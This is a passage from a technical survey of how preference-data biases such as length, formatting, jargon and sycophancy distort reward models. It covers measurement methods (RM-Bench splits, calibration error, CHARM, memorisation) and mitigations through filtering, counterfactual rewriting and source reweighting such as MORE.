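| Right answer is | Wrong answer is short | Wrong answer is long | Wrong answer is long with Markdown |
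|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 45% | 35% |
| Long | 85% | 72% | 55% |
| Long with Markdown | 90% | 80% | 71% |

The three splits are averages over parts of this table:

- Easy: the right answer has the richer style. (85 + 90 + 80) / 3 = 85%
- Normal: both answers have the same style. (70 + 72 + 71) / 3 = 71%
- Hard: the wrong answer has the richer style. (45 + 35 + 55) / 3 = 45%

A model that judged only by style would score 100% on Easy, 0% on Hard and about 50% on Normal. Its overall average would be 50%, the same as random guessing, so a style bias can be identified from the gap between Easy and Hard but not from the average alone.

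In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model barely penalized a factual error. It gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement". Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong sentence's score to 4.66, above that of the correct one.

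The invented table resembles a real case. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the Skywork pairs without correction. Averaged over five runs, it scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. The best overall model in Liu and colleagues' 2024 ranking had a similar profile, with 46.6% on Hard. Newer models trained on many millions of curated pairs do much better, though Fein and colleagues found the reversed length bias in some of them.

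A high Hard score is therefore not enough either. In the 2024 ranking, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model scored by the probabilities it gives to answers, had the best Hard score among the top twenty models, at 69.4%. Its Easy score was only 57.5%, which suggests that it favoured plain answers. A developer should look for a high Normal score and a small gap between the splits.

RM-Bench tests only for length and Markdown bias, so a model can do well on it and still favour jargon or flattery. The evidence that it predicts the quality of the trained policy is also weak. Across four reward models, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between RM-Bench scores and the downstream task performance of policies trained with PPO. The correlation for RewardBench, the older benchmark, was 0.21.

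### Calibration error

Skew and RM-Bench measure which answer the model ranks first. Calibration error measures whether the model's confidence is justified. The usual version, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines it, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × | average confidence in bin b − accuracy in bin b |

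Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a reward model makes 100 predictions with 60% confidence and gets 60 right, and another 100 with 90% confidence and gets 75 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is zero in the first bin and 15 percentage points in the second. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 percentage points.

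A reward model's confidence is the sigmoid of the gap between the two answers' scores. *RewardUQ* (2026) computes the error on a test set that includes every pair in both orders, so the order in which a dataset stores the answers has no effect.

A low calibration error doesn't rule out bias. The length-only model is 60% confident in every pair and right in 60% of them, so its calibration error on held-out pairs is zero. *Know What You Don't Know* warns that always predicting the average success rate gives a perfect calibration score. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, and a good one is harder to get this way. The length-only model gets 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% for every pair.

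Calibration error depends heavily on the choice of test pairs. On pairs where the shorter answer is always right, the length-only model is still 60% confident but always wrong, so its calibration error rises from zero to 60%. *WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error of 2.76% on RM-Bench's Normal pairs, after fitting a rescaling of the score gaps on half of them and testing on the other half. That is a good result, but both answers in a Normal pair have the same style, so it does not measure the model's confidence when style and correctness conflict.

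Calibration figures from different papers are hard to compare. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration errors on RewardBench ranging from 26.72% for an untrained baseline to 5.18% for the best model, which was also far more accurate. For detecting dataset bias, it is more useful to compare one model's calibration error on two test sets. If the error is small on held-out pairs and large on RM-Bench Hard, the model's confidence depends on style cues that no longer predict which response is preferred.

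### Favouring particular generators

The tests described so far need a list of suspect features. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does not need one because it compares whole language models. It used five reward models to score many language models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval questions, then compared each language model's average score with its Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, the public site where users vote between anonymous answers.

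Elo ratings translate into expected win rates. If model O has rating E_O and model R has rating E_R, then O should win

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_R − E_O) / 400))

of its comparisons, so a lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64%. Zhu and colleagues compare this with P̂, the average win probability that the reward model's scores imply:

mismatch = | P̂ − P | / max(P, 1 − P)

If two models have equal ratings but the reward model gives one of them an 80% chance of winning, the mismatch is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

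Reward scores rose with Elo overall, but some models scored far above their rating. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model tuned directly on preference pairs. Its average reward sometimes exceeded that of much stronger models. Its mismatch against GPT-4o-mini ranged from 0.162 to 0.639 across the five reward models. The highest value came from the Skywork model, whose mismatch was 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning but 0.89 on factual questions.

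Zhu and colleagues used reward models to score the answers of all 228 models on AlpacaEval, and the top 60 included many small models trained with preference optimisation. The reward models seem to favour models trained this way, and the researchers suggest that shared training data may be the cause.

Formatting explains part of this bias. When the Skywork model chose between answers from Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO and GPT-4o-mini, emojis appeared 357 times in the chosen answers and 150 times in the rejected ones. Zhu and colleagues suspect that many subtler habits of phrasing also contribute. Similarly, Fein and colleagues report that reward models scored text higher or lower depending on how closely it resembled a particular language model's style.

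Chatbot Arena users themselves favour lists and bold text, as the audit figures showed, so a reward model could match the Elo ratings perfectly and still have the same bias. The mismatch measures disagreement with Arena voters, so a developer whose users have different preferences needs other ratings.

### What the model memorises

Verhoeven and colleagues looked at the training process itself. They wanted to know which pairs a reward model gets right through a general rule and which it gets right only because it has seen them. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, compares the two situations for each pair:

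memorisation = E[ p(y⁺ beats y⁻) | pair in training ] − E[ p(y⁺ beats y⁻) | pair held out ]

A pair with an average probability of 0.95 after training on it and 0.40 without it has a memorisation score of 0.55. A pair with 0.95 and 0.93 scores 0.02, because the model already learned to predict it from other data. A pair with 0.45 and 0.43 scores 0.02 too, but the model gets it wrong either way, so the researchers also analysed the two probabilities separately.

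To estimate the averages, the team trained the same reward model on 25 subsets of each dataset, with each pair appearing in 20 of them. They split the data by annotator so that no model was tested on pairs from someone whose other choices it had trained on. The reward models started from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The datasets were PRISM, with about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 people, and the English part of Community Alignment, with about 137,000 pairs from 770 people. The team then trained a small network to predict memorisation from 84 features of each pair and the datasets' own metadata.

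In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written the answers. The reward models' average scores ranked the 21 generators in nearly the same order as people's ratings did. That is partly legitimate, since some generators do write better answers. But the reward models had also learned to rely on generator style and had memorized the exceptions. On pairs where an answer from a less popular generator won, they did much worse than on other pairs if they had not trained on them, and only moderately worse if they had.

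Community Alignment has only one generator, so the reward models could not use this shortcut. They did much worse on unseen pairs from annotators with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain this. Unlike the other annotators, almost all of this group had joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's creators ran to reach less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore treat the effect as an artefact of data collection. But education and recruitment wave overlap so heavily that these data can't rule out a real difference in preferences, in which case the model would be failing a minority of its annotators.

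The reward models also memorised easy pairs. PRISM's annotators rated each answer from 1 to 100, so the ratings show how strongly they preferred one answer to another. The stronger the preference, the more confident the models became on training pairs, while their confidence on unseen pairs barely changed. This can happen because widening the gap between two answers' rewards lowers the Bradley-Terry loss even when the model already ranks the pair correctly. Ideally, the model would memorise only close and controversial cases. The PRISM result is partly due to the training loss, which included a term that favoured larger gaps where the ratings differed more. Community Alignment is better evidence because its loss had no such term, and an estimate of preference strength from repeated prompts was the strongest predictor of memorisation there.

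As the amplification example would suggest, the models defaulted to the longer or more complex answer on unseen pairs and had to memorise the pairs in which it lost. In some of the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs, the winning answer was a single word. The models also learned to favour compliance as a general rule and memorised the pairs in which a refusal won as exceptions.

The team deliberately trained these reward models for three epochs, although one gave the best accuracy, so a model from an ordinary training run would probably memorise less. The models were also small, but a more limited repeat of the experiment with a three-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The analysis is correlational. It identifies features associated with memorisation but does not intervene on the model to test whether they cause it.

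If a reward model has learned the habits of particular generators and annotators, testing it on held-out pairs from those same generators and annotators will overstate how well it generalizes. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out entire groups of users or entire generators. They cite the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where accuracy dropped markedly after its creators filtered out prompts resembling common training data. With a pooled dataset, developers can leave out one source at a time, train on the rest and test on the missing source. A large drop in accuracy means that the model relied on something specific to the other sources, or that the missing source's annotators wanted something different. Developers have to read the failed pairs to find out which.

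## Filtering and rewriting the preference pairs

The most direct way to deal with a bias is to change the data that caused it. Developers can delete or relabel the pairs that reflect the bias, or add new pairs that contradict it.

### Filtering with a reward model

Nobody can read millions of pairs, so filtering usually relies on a model. A common rule is to keep a pair only if an existing reward model gives the preferred answer a higher score. If that model has the same bias as the data, filtering makes the bias worse. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of pairs, and the filter is a reward model that scores answers by length alone. The filter keeps exactly those 60%, so the longer answer wins every remaining pair. Flipping the labels of the other 40% instead of deleting those pairs has the same effect.

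In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) checked several filters against human judgment. When they filtered with an earlier eight-billion-parameter Skywork model, people agreed with 69% of the labels it kept but only 57% of its flips, which is little better than chance. The team's own filter combined two reward models whose training used carefully checked human labels. People agreed with 86% of the labels this filter kept and 92% of its flips.

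### Curating 40 million pairs

To get those checked labels, Liu, Zeng and colleagues started from a pool of 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. They first curated about a million of them over eight rounds, each with four steps:

1. Annotators check a sample of pairs. They can use search engines and language models, and have code run to see if it works, but they make the final judgment themselves.
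2. The team trains a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tests it on the human-checked pairs.
3. For each human-checked pair, a program retrieves similar pairs from the unchecked data. It retrieves eight if the reward model ranked the checked pair wrongly, and fewer if the model was right and confident (two at 80% confidence).
4. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.

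The team filtered the rest of the pool automatically, using the best reward model from these rounds, a second reward model trained only on human-checked pairs, and language-model judges for disputed cases. 26 million pairs remained. The team also trained an experimental model on these pairs plus discarded pairs with their labels flipped.

The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, where the Hard split pairs a correct answer with a wrong one in a richer style.

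| Reward model | Training pairs | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, Llama 8B | 80,000 | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% |
| New model, Llama 8B | 26 million | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| New model, Llama 8B, with flipped pairs | Up to 40 million | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| New model, Qwen3 8B | 26 million | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| New model, Qwen3 0.6B | 26 million | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |

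The earlier model's Easy score looks too low. Zhu and colleagues measured 88.4% on Easy and 47.5% on Hard for the same model, a gap of about 41 points. The new Llama model's gap is much smaller, at 10.5 points. The team removed training pairs that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, which makes it less likely that the model had seen the test. But with the same 26 million pairs, the Qwen model of the same size still had a gap of about 22 points and the smallest one had a gap of 35 points, so good data doesn't remove the bias from every base model.

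Human checking seems to have been crucial. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. After eight rounds, filtering with human checking gave an average benchmark score of 79.0, or 83.0 with flipped pairs added. Filtering with only a reward model and language models gave about 74.

Human annotation improved the reward model by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had written guidelines for each pair and access to search engines and other tools.

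Fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification. Liu, Zeng and colleagues assume a price of $0.50 per pair in a budgeting example, at which labelling would cost less than $250,000, before computing costs. That price seems low for work that can involve checking facts and running code. A smaller project could still achieve a lot, since about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an eight-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues object that good preference data is expensive and that human intuition limits how finely curation can shape a reward model.

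Curation can also remove legitimate disagreement. The guidelines tell annotators which qualities to look for in each answer, and the team acknowledges that this may miss minority preferences. The team also did not check the flipped pairs thoroughly.

### Adding counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual augmentation is much cheaper than curating a whole pool. It adds pairs in which the answer with an unwanted feature loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues applied it to reward models that had already been trained on the Skywork pairs:

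1. Choose a feature, such as jargon, and tag the answers that contain it.
2. Select pairs in which neither answer has the feature.
3. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature.
4. Pair the original chosen answer with the rewritten one, and label the rewritten one as rejected.
5. Fine-tune the reward model on the new pairs, for some features with a few hundred ordinary Chatbot Arena examples mixed in.

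The new pairs need no new human labels because the chosen answer was already better, and adding jargon to the rejected answer shouldn't change that. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 2 points and the rejected one 1 point, for a loss of 0.31. If jargon raises the rejected answer's score to 2.5 points, the loss becomes 0.97, and training pushes the model to stop rewarding jargon. If the jargon doesn't affect the score, the new pair changes the model no more than the original would.

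Averaged over the five features, the conflict rate (how often the reward model disagreed with the human majority) fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The results for individual features, in percentage points, were much less even:

| Feature | Rewritten pairs | Change in skew | Change in conflict rate | 95% interval for conflict rate |
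|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | 750 | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. A simple calculation helps explain why. Let h be the share of pairs in which people prefer the version with more of the feature. Suppose fine-tuning makes the reward model switch away from that version in a fraction d of pairs, regardless of their content. The switch removes a conflict when people preferred the other version and creates one when they didn't, so

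change in conflict rate ≈ −d × (1 − 2h)

For jargon, h is 0.209 and d is 25.8 points, so the formula predicts a fall of 15.0 points. The actual fall was 17.0. For length, the formula predicts a fall of 5.0 points, and the actual fall was 3.4. It predicts no change for sycophancy, because people were evenly split on it, and an increase for structured answers, because people usually liked them. A general dislike of each feature would produce roughly these results. They give little sign that the models learned when jargon or a longer answer is appropriate.

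The team then corrected length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 rewritten pairs for each. The conflict rates fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points, about as much as when each bias was corrected separately. The models still chose the longer version in 45.2% of pairs, well above the human rate of about a third. Their rate of choosing the version with more jargon fell to about 23%, close to the human rate. The joint correction lowered the RewardBench score by only about 0.9%.

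### Finding the features automatically

Bharadwaj and colleagues had to choose their five features in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to propose features. The model reads a prompt and two answers and describes what might have made the reward model score one answer higher. For example, it might suggest that the higher-scoring answer restates the user's situation.

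The team tests each suggestion by rewriting both answers. If the suggestion is right, adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower that score. The team trains the explainer first on examples written by GPT-4o, and then to favour suggestions that pass both tests. For the reward model FsfairX, 48% of the suggestions from a four-billion-parameter explainer passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. More than half still failed at least one test, so the tests remain necessary.

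To find biases, He and colleagues ran the explainer on 50 pairs for each reward model. They kept a suggestion only if it passed both tests and came from a pair where the reward model disagreed with the human label. For RM-Mistral-7B this produced six features:

- padding
- polished, expert-sounding wording
- restating the user's context
- covering more than the user asked
- overly decisive wording
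- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

GPT-4o then added these features to rejected answers, as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' method. A separate GPT-4o call checked whether the original chosen answer was still better and whether only the rewritten answer had the feature. Of the 3,000 pairs sampled for RM-Mistral-7B, 775 passed this check and a length filter.

The team fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of new targeted pairs and ordinary ones. It also fine-tuned a control model on the same total amount of ordinary data, which shows how much of any gain comes from extra training. Each cell below gives accuracy for the original model, the control and the model trained on the mix, in that order. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test for biases, and JudgeBench tests general ability to pick the better answer.

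| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

For the two older models, ordinary data alone produced more than half of the gain on RewardHackBench, while the targeted pairs produced most of the gain on JudgeBiasBench. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared their corrected models only with the originals, so some of their improvement may also have come from extra training. The newer Skywork model gained less than half a point over its control on either bias test. Its training data had already been through the large-scale curation described above, which may have left less bias to correct.

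### Measuring sensitivity during training

Rewritten answers can also show which pairs to trust less. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the chosen answer to remove surface features and checks how much its lead over the rejected answer changes. Pairs whose lead depends heavily on formatting or length get a lower weight in training, and the rewritten answers are not used as training examples.

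The rewriting uses fixed rules rather than a language model. The rules remove headings, bullet points and bold text, cut repeated sentences, and replace flattering or formulaic phrases with neutral ones. They shorten a chosen answer only if it is much longer than the rejected one. A rewrite must keep at least 55% of the original's tokens, or 85% for mathematics and 75% for code. Rewrites of mathematics and code must also keep every number.

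Let m be the chosen answer's lead before rewriting and m′ its lead afterwards. At each training step, the current reward model scores the original answers and the rewrites, and the method computes

sensitivity = average |m − m′| + μ × (share of rewrites with m′ below zero)

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

where μ sets the extra penalty for rewrites that make the rejected answer win. Suppose the chosen answer leads by 1.2 points, by 0.9 without its formatting, and by 0.5 after shortening. The average change is 0.5 and the ranking never flips, so the pair counts half as much as normal.

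Liu, Miao and colleagues trained Qwen3 reward models on HelpSteer3. On RM-Bench Hard, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the four-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the eight-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on Easy stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline and accuracy on Normal rose, so the models hadn't simply learned to prefer plain answers. The extra scoring added about 12 to 13% overhead to training.

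Computing the weights only once, before training, reduced the smaller model's Hard score to 38.5%, below its score with no reweighting. At that point the reward model hasn't learned any preferences, so it can't be used to identify the pairs that will teach it shortcuts. Updating the weights more often during training steadily improved the result. Training directly on the rewritten pairs, with the rewritten answer labelled as chosen, reduced overall RM-Bench accuracy from 73.1% to between 71.8% and 72.6%, still well above the 69.0% baseline.

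The method checks only the chosen answer, so it can miss a shortcut in the rejected one. It also measures sensitivity in raw reward points, so it can down-weight a pair just because the model's scores have become more spread out.

### Correcting for particular generators

CHARM corrects a reward model's preference for a particular language model by using Chatbot Arena ratings to relabel pairs. Zhu and colleagues had an overrated model, Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, and a reference model, GPT-4o-mini, answer 20,000 prompts from Preference-700K. The reward model scored all the answers, and the team looked for a constant Δ that satisfied

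average of σ(Gemma's score + Δ − GPT-4o-mini's score) = Gemma's expected win rate from the ratings

Suppose Gemma's leads on four prompts are 3, 1, 0.5 and −1 points. The reward model gives it an average win probability of 64%. If the ratings imply 50%, Δ is about −0.82, and the adjusted leads are 2.18, 0.18, −0.32 and −1.82. The third pair's label changes because Gemma's 0.5-point lead was smaller than the 0.82-point correction. The team then fine-tunes the reward model on the adjusted labels.

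Fine-tuning the earlier Skywork model on the relabelled pairs raised its accuracy on RM-Bench's chat questions from 68.7% to 73.9%, and its overall accuracy from 69.9% to 71.5%. Fine-tuning on the same pairs without relabelling raised overall accuracy only to 70.0%, so most of the gain came from the relabelling. Fitting a separate Δ for each of six types of prompt raised overall accuracy to 72.3%. The team also used the corrected reward model to label data for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, rose from 72.1% to 74.5%. With the uncorrected reward model, the score rose only to 72.3%.

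The other four reward models gained less. Overall accuracy fell slightly for the one that had overrated Gemma least, and three of the five scored 1.2 to 2.3 points lower on RM-Bench Hard after the correction. CHARM is therefore better suited to correcting a reward model's large, known preference for one generator than to correcting general style bias.

### How rewriting can introduce new biases

Rewriting an answer to change one feature often changes others. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make an answer longer "but change *nothing* else", which is hardly possible. In their example of verbosity, the longer answer about exercise also has more jargon and adds facts about cortisol and 30-minute workouts. If a pair like this teaches a reward model to penalise length, it may also teach it to penalise useful detail. The rewriting model used by He and colleagues had to identify the exact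 phrases that showed a behaviour before editing them, and two language models rated the edits above 9 out of 10 on average. One of those judges was the rewriting model itself, so a sample checked by people would be more convincing.

Always putting a feature in the rejected answer can also create the opposite bias. After Bharadwaj and colleagues' correction, the reward models chose structured answers less often, although their original preference for structure had matched people's. CHARM had a similar effect on the labels. Emojis had been more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones, but afterwards they were only 0.61 times as common. The ratio for bold text fell from 1.25 to 0.87, even though Arena voters tend to favour bold text.

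RewardExplainer's list carries a similar risk, because a good answer sometimes needs a precise statement of uncertainty. Developers can reduce this risk by including pairs in which the feature belongs in the better answer, and by stopping when the model's skew matches people's instead of trying to eliminate the skew.

The rewriting model can also leave its own style in the data. In both counterfactual methods, GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer and left the chosen one unchanged. A reward model could therefore lower its loss by learning to penalise GPT-4o's phrasing, and the experiments with added bold text showed that a few consistent pairs can create a strong preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues' test wouldn't detect that penalty because GPT-4o rewrote both answers in every test pair. A simple safeguard is to have the same model rewrite the chosen answer too, without adding the feature,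 so that both answers share its style.

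## Weighting whole data sources

Filtering and rewriting change the pairs in a pool. Reweighting keeps the pairs and changes how much each source counts in the training loss:

loss = Σᵢ λᵢ × average loss on source i, where no λᵢ is negative and the λᵢ add up to 1

Plain pooling sets λᵢ to source i's share of the pairs. Developers can choose other weights, although good ones are hard to find. They can apply the weights either by scaling each source's loss or by drawing pairs from some sources more often, which has the same effect on average.

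### Fixed mixing ratios

The simplest alternative to plain pooling is to give every source the same weight. In Preference-700K, this would cut UltraFeedback's share of the loss from 43% to 12.5% and raise Distilabel-Orca's from 0.9% to 12.5%. Each Orca pair would count 49 times as much as an UltraFeedback pair. Equal weights stop the largest source from dominating, but they magnify any bias in the smallest.

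Neither rule is a safe default. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels et al., 2025) compared them using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a mix of UltraFeedback and safety data, drawing equally from both sources raised the average benchmark score from 49.4 to 53.2. For a mix of Chatbot Arena, coding and safety data, drawing equally lowered the average from 51.0 to 45.0, and the score on MBPP, a programming test, fell from 50.0 to 27.7.

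The right ratio also depends on the goal. For the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues benchmarked popular preference datasets one at a time. A set of 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes scored 69.4% on a test of agreement with human preferences but only 58.4% on RM-Bench. UltraFeedback scored 64.4% and 71.8% on the same tests. A developer would give the Arena data more weight to match voters and less to resist style bias.

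Many teams set the ratio between sources by how much data they collect from each. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a pool of 82,000 pairs, about half of them from HelpSteer3 and an eighth from HelpSteer2. The rest is in-house data, including pairs in which a stronger model wrote the bad answer and a weaker one the good answer. Searching for the best ratio takes a lot of compute because each candidate needs its own training run. Trying every combination of three settings for eight sources would take 6,561 runs.

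### How MORE sets the weights

Multi-Objective Reward learning (MORE), which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this search by choosing new weights for every batch. It builds on their split of the reward into a shared part and a drift from each source:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + Σᵢ λᵢ dᵢ(x, y)

Here r* is the shared part and dᵢ is the drift from source i. The Bradley-Terry loss falls as the gap between chosen and rejected scores widens, whichever part widens it, so ordinary training enlarges the drift too. MORE tries to choose weights that make the drifts cancel. Each training step has four parts:

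1. Draw a mixed batch with the same number of pairs from every source. Zeng and colleagues used 16 pairs from each of five sources.
2. Run the batch through the model and compute the gradient of each source's loss with respect to the reward head, the final linear layer.
3. Use a Frank-Wolfe solver to find the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible.
4. Multiply each source's loss by its weight and update the whole model.

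With gᵢ for the reward-head gradient of source i, the solver's objective is

λ = argmin ‖ Σᵢ λᵢ gᵢ ‖², where no λᵢ is negative and the λᵢ add up to 1

Using only the head keeps this cheap, since the head has a few thousand parameters and the full model has billions. It also makes the gradients easy to interpret. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected answers, one pair contributes

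−(1 − σ(gap)) × (z⁺ − z⁻)

and gᵢ is the average over the source's pairs. A source therefore has a long gradient when the model ranks its pairs wrongly and the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones in a consistent way.

The solver comes from *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018). It starts with equal weights and finds the source whose gradient has the smallest inner product with the current weighted sum of the gradients. It then shifts weight to that source by the amount that shortens the sum most, and repeats until the shifts become negligible.

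The derivation minimises the gradient of the drift alone, but nobody can observe the drift separately, so the solver minimises the gradient of the whole loss instead. Suppose the model has one parameter, the shared gradient is 1, and two sources add drifts of 1 and −0.5, giving full gradients of 2 and 0.5. Weights of 1/3 and 2/3 would cancel the drift and leave the shared gradient of 1. The solver instead puts all the weight on the second source, because 0.5 is the smallest gradient available, and that source's drift cancels half of the shared gradient.

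### Which sources gain weight

For two sources, Sener and Koltun give the solution in closed form:

λ₁ = (g₂ − g₁) · g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖², cut off at 0 and 1, and λ₂ = 1 − λ₁

For example, a pool might have 90% of its pairs from source 1, with a gradient of (2, 0), and 10% from source 2, with a gradient of (0, 1). Then g₂ − g₁ is (−2, 1), its inner product with g₂ is 1, and its squared length is 5, so the weights are 0.2 for source 1 and 0.8 for source 2. The last two columns of the table show how fast each source's loss falls, per unit of step size, when training follows the combined gradient.

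| Weighting | Weights | Combined gradient | Fall in source 1's loss | Fall in source 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By size | 0.9 / 0.1 | (1.8, 0.1) | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Equal | 0.5 / 0.5 | (1.0, 0.5) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Minimum-norm | 0.2 / 0.8 | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Weighting by size lowers the loss on source 1 at 36 times the rate of source 2, while minimum-norm weighting lowers both at the same rate. Sener and Koltun explain that, in general, either the shortest weighted combination of the sources' gradients is zero or a small enough descent step along it lowers the loss on every source. The method therefore never raises the loss on one source to lower it on another, provided the steps are small enough.

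The rule reduces the weight of the source with the larger gradient, which *Elastic Multi-Gradient Descent for Parallel Continual Learning* (2024) identifies as a limitation. That source may be biased, but it may also just be harder. If the first coordinate in the example represents factual accuracy and the second represents length, then source 1 contains difficult factual questions, source 2 rewards long answers, and MORE gives 80% of the weight to source 2, the biased one. A source with random labels can also gain weight, because early in training its pairs push the model in opposite directions and their average gradient tends to be small.

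MORE works best when the sources have the same quality signal but opposite biases. If the gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with length again in the second coordinate, the solver assigns equal weights and the length components cancel. Weighting 90/10 by size would leave a length component of 0.8.

### What MORE achieved

Zeng and colleagues trained reward models on the five sources from their single-source comparison. The table gives average accuracy and calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) over held-out pairs from all five.

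| Base model | Accuracy, ordinary mixing | Accuracy, MORE | Calibration error, ordinary mixing | Calibration error, MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.4% | 63.3% | 0.0541 | 0.0364 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 64.0% | 64.0% | 0.0456 | 0.0366 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 70.1% | 70.3% | 0.0570 | 0.0458 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 70.9% | 70.3% | 0.0561 | 0.0502 |

MORE's clearest gain was in calibration on HH-RLHF, where it halved LLaMA2-7B's calibration error from 0.0284 to 0.0143. Accuracy stayed about the same (72.40% with ordinary mixing and 72.32% with MORE). Over all five sources, the benefit shrank as models grew, from a 33% reduction in calibration error for the smallest model to 11% for the largest.

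The ordinary mixing in this comparison was already balanced. Summaries made up 43% of the original pairs and WebGPT 8%, but Zeng and colleagues resampled every source to 40,000 pairs. The experiment therefore compares adaptive weights with equal ones and can't show how much MORE would help when one source dominates the pool.

MORE may improve calibration simply by regularising the model, rather than by cancelling drift. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that minimum-norm weighting tends to stop short of minimising the total loss, and so acts as a regulariser, much like stopping training early. MORE's scores fit this account. For LLaMA2-7B, the average extreme positive score gap on helpfulness pairs fell from 1.05 with ordinary mixing to 0.81 with MORE, which lowers the model's confidence from 74% to 69%.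 Dividing all the scores by a constant would also reduce overconfidence, but Zeng and colleagues did not include that baseline.

They also tested the effect on a policy by having Alpaca, an instruction-tuned seven-billion-parameter model, write four answers per prompt and fine-tuning it on the answer each reward model scored highest. With LLaMA2-7B reward models, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with MORE in 45% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 32%, with 23% ties. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to better calibration, but calibration alone can't be the cause, because halving every score changes a model's confidence without changing which of four answers comes first. MORE must have changed some rankings in a way that average accuracy on pairs didn't capture. It is unclear whether those changes reduced bias, because GPT-4 has its own biases and its helpfulness prompt asked for information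 that was "direct, accurate, helpful, abundant", which could favour longer answers.

MORE is early work on models that are now old, and none of its tests directly measured a preference for length or formatting. Evidence from other kinds of multi-task training gives little reason to expect much from minimum-norm weighting. Kurin and colleagues tested it and several other specialised optimisers on image recognition and simulated robotics, and none consistently beat a plain sum of losses with standard regularisation. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) and *AutoScale* (2025) report that well-chosen fixed weights can match specialised optimisers, though finding those weights takes a lot of compute. *AutoScale* proposes finding them within a single training run.

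### Training for the worst source

Another approach is to minimise the loss on whichever source the model currently handles worst. In practice, the algorithm raises the weights of high-loss sources gradually:

new λᵢ ∝ old λᵢ × exp(η × loss on source i)

where η controls the speed. If two sources start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.65 and 0.35, with η = 1, the first source's weight rises to 57% after one update to each and 95% after ten. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies this rule to groups of annotators or sources when training a policy directly on preferences. It tends to move weight in the opposite direction from MORE, towards the harder source.

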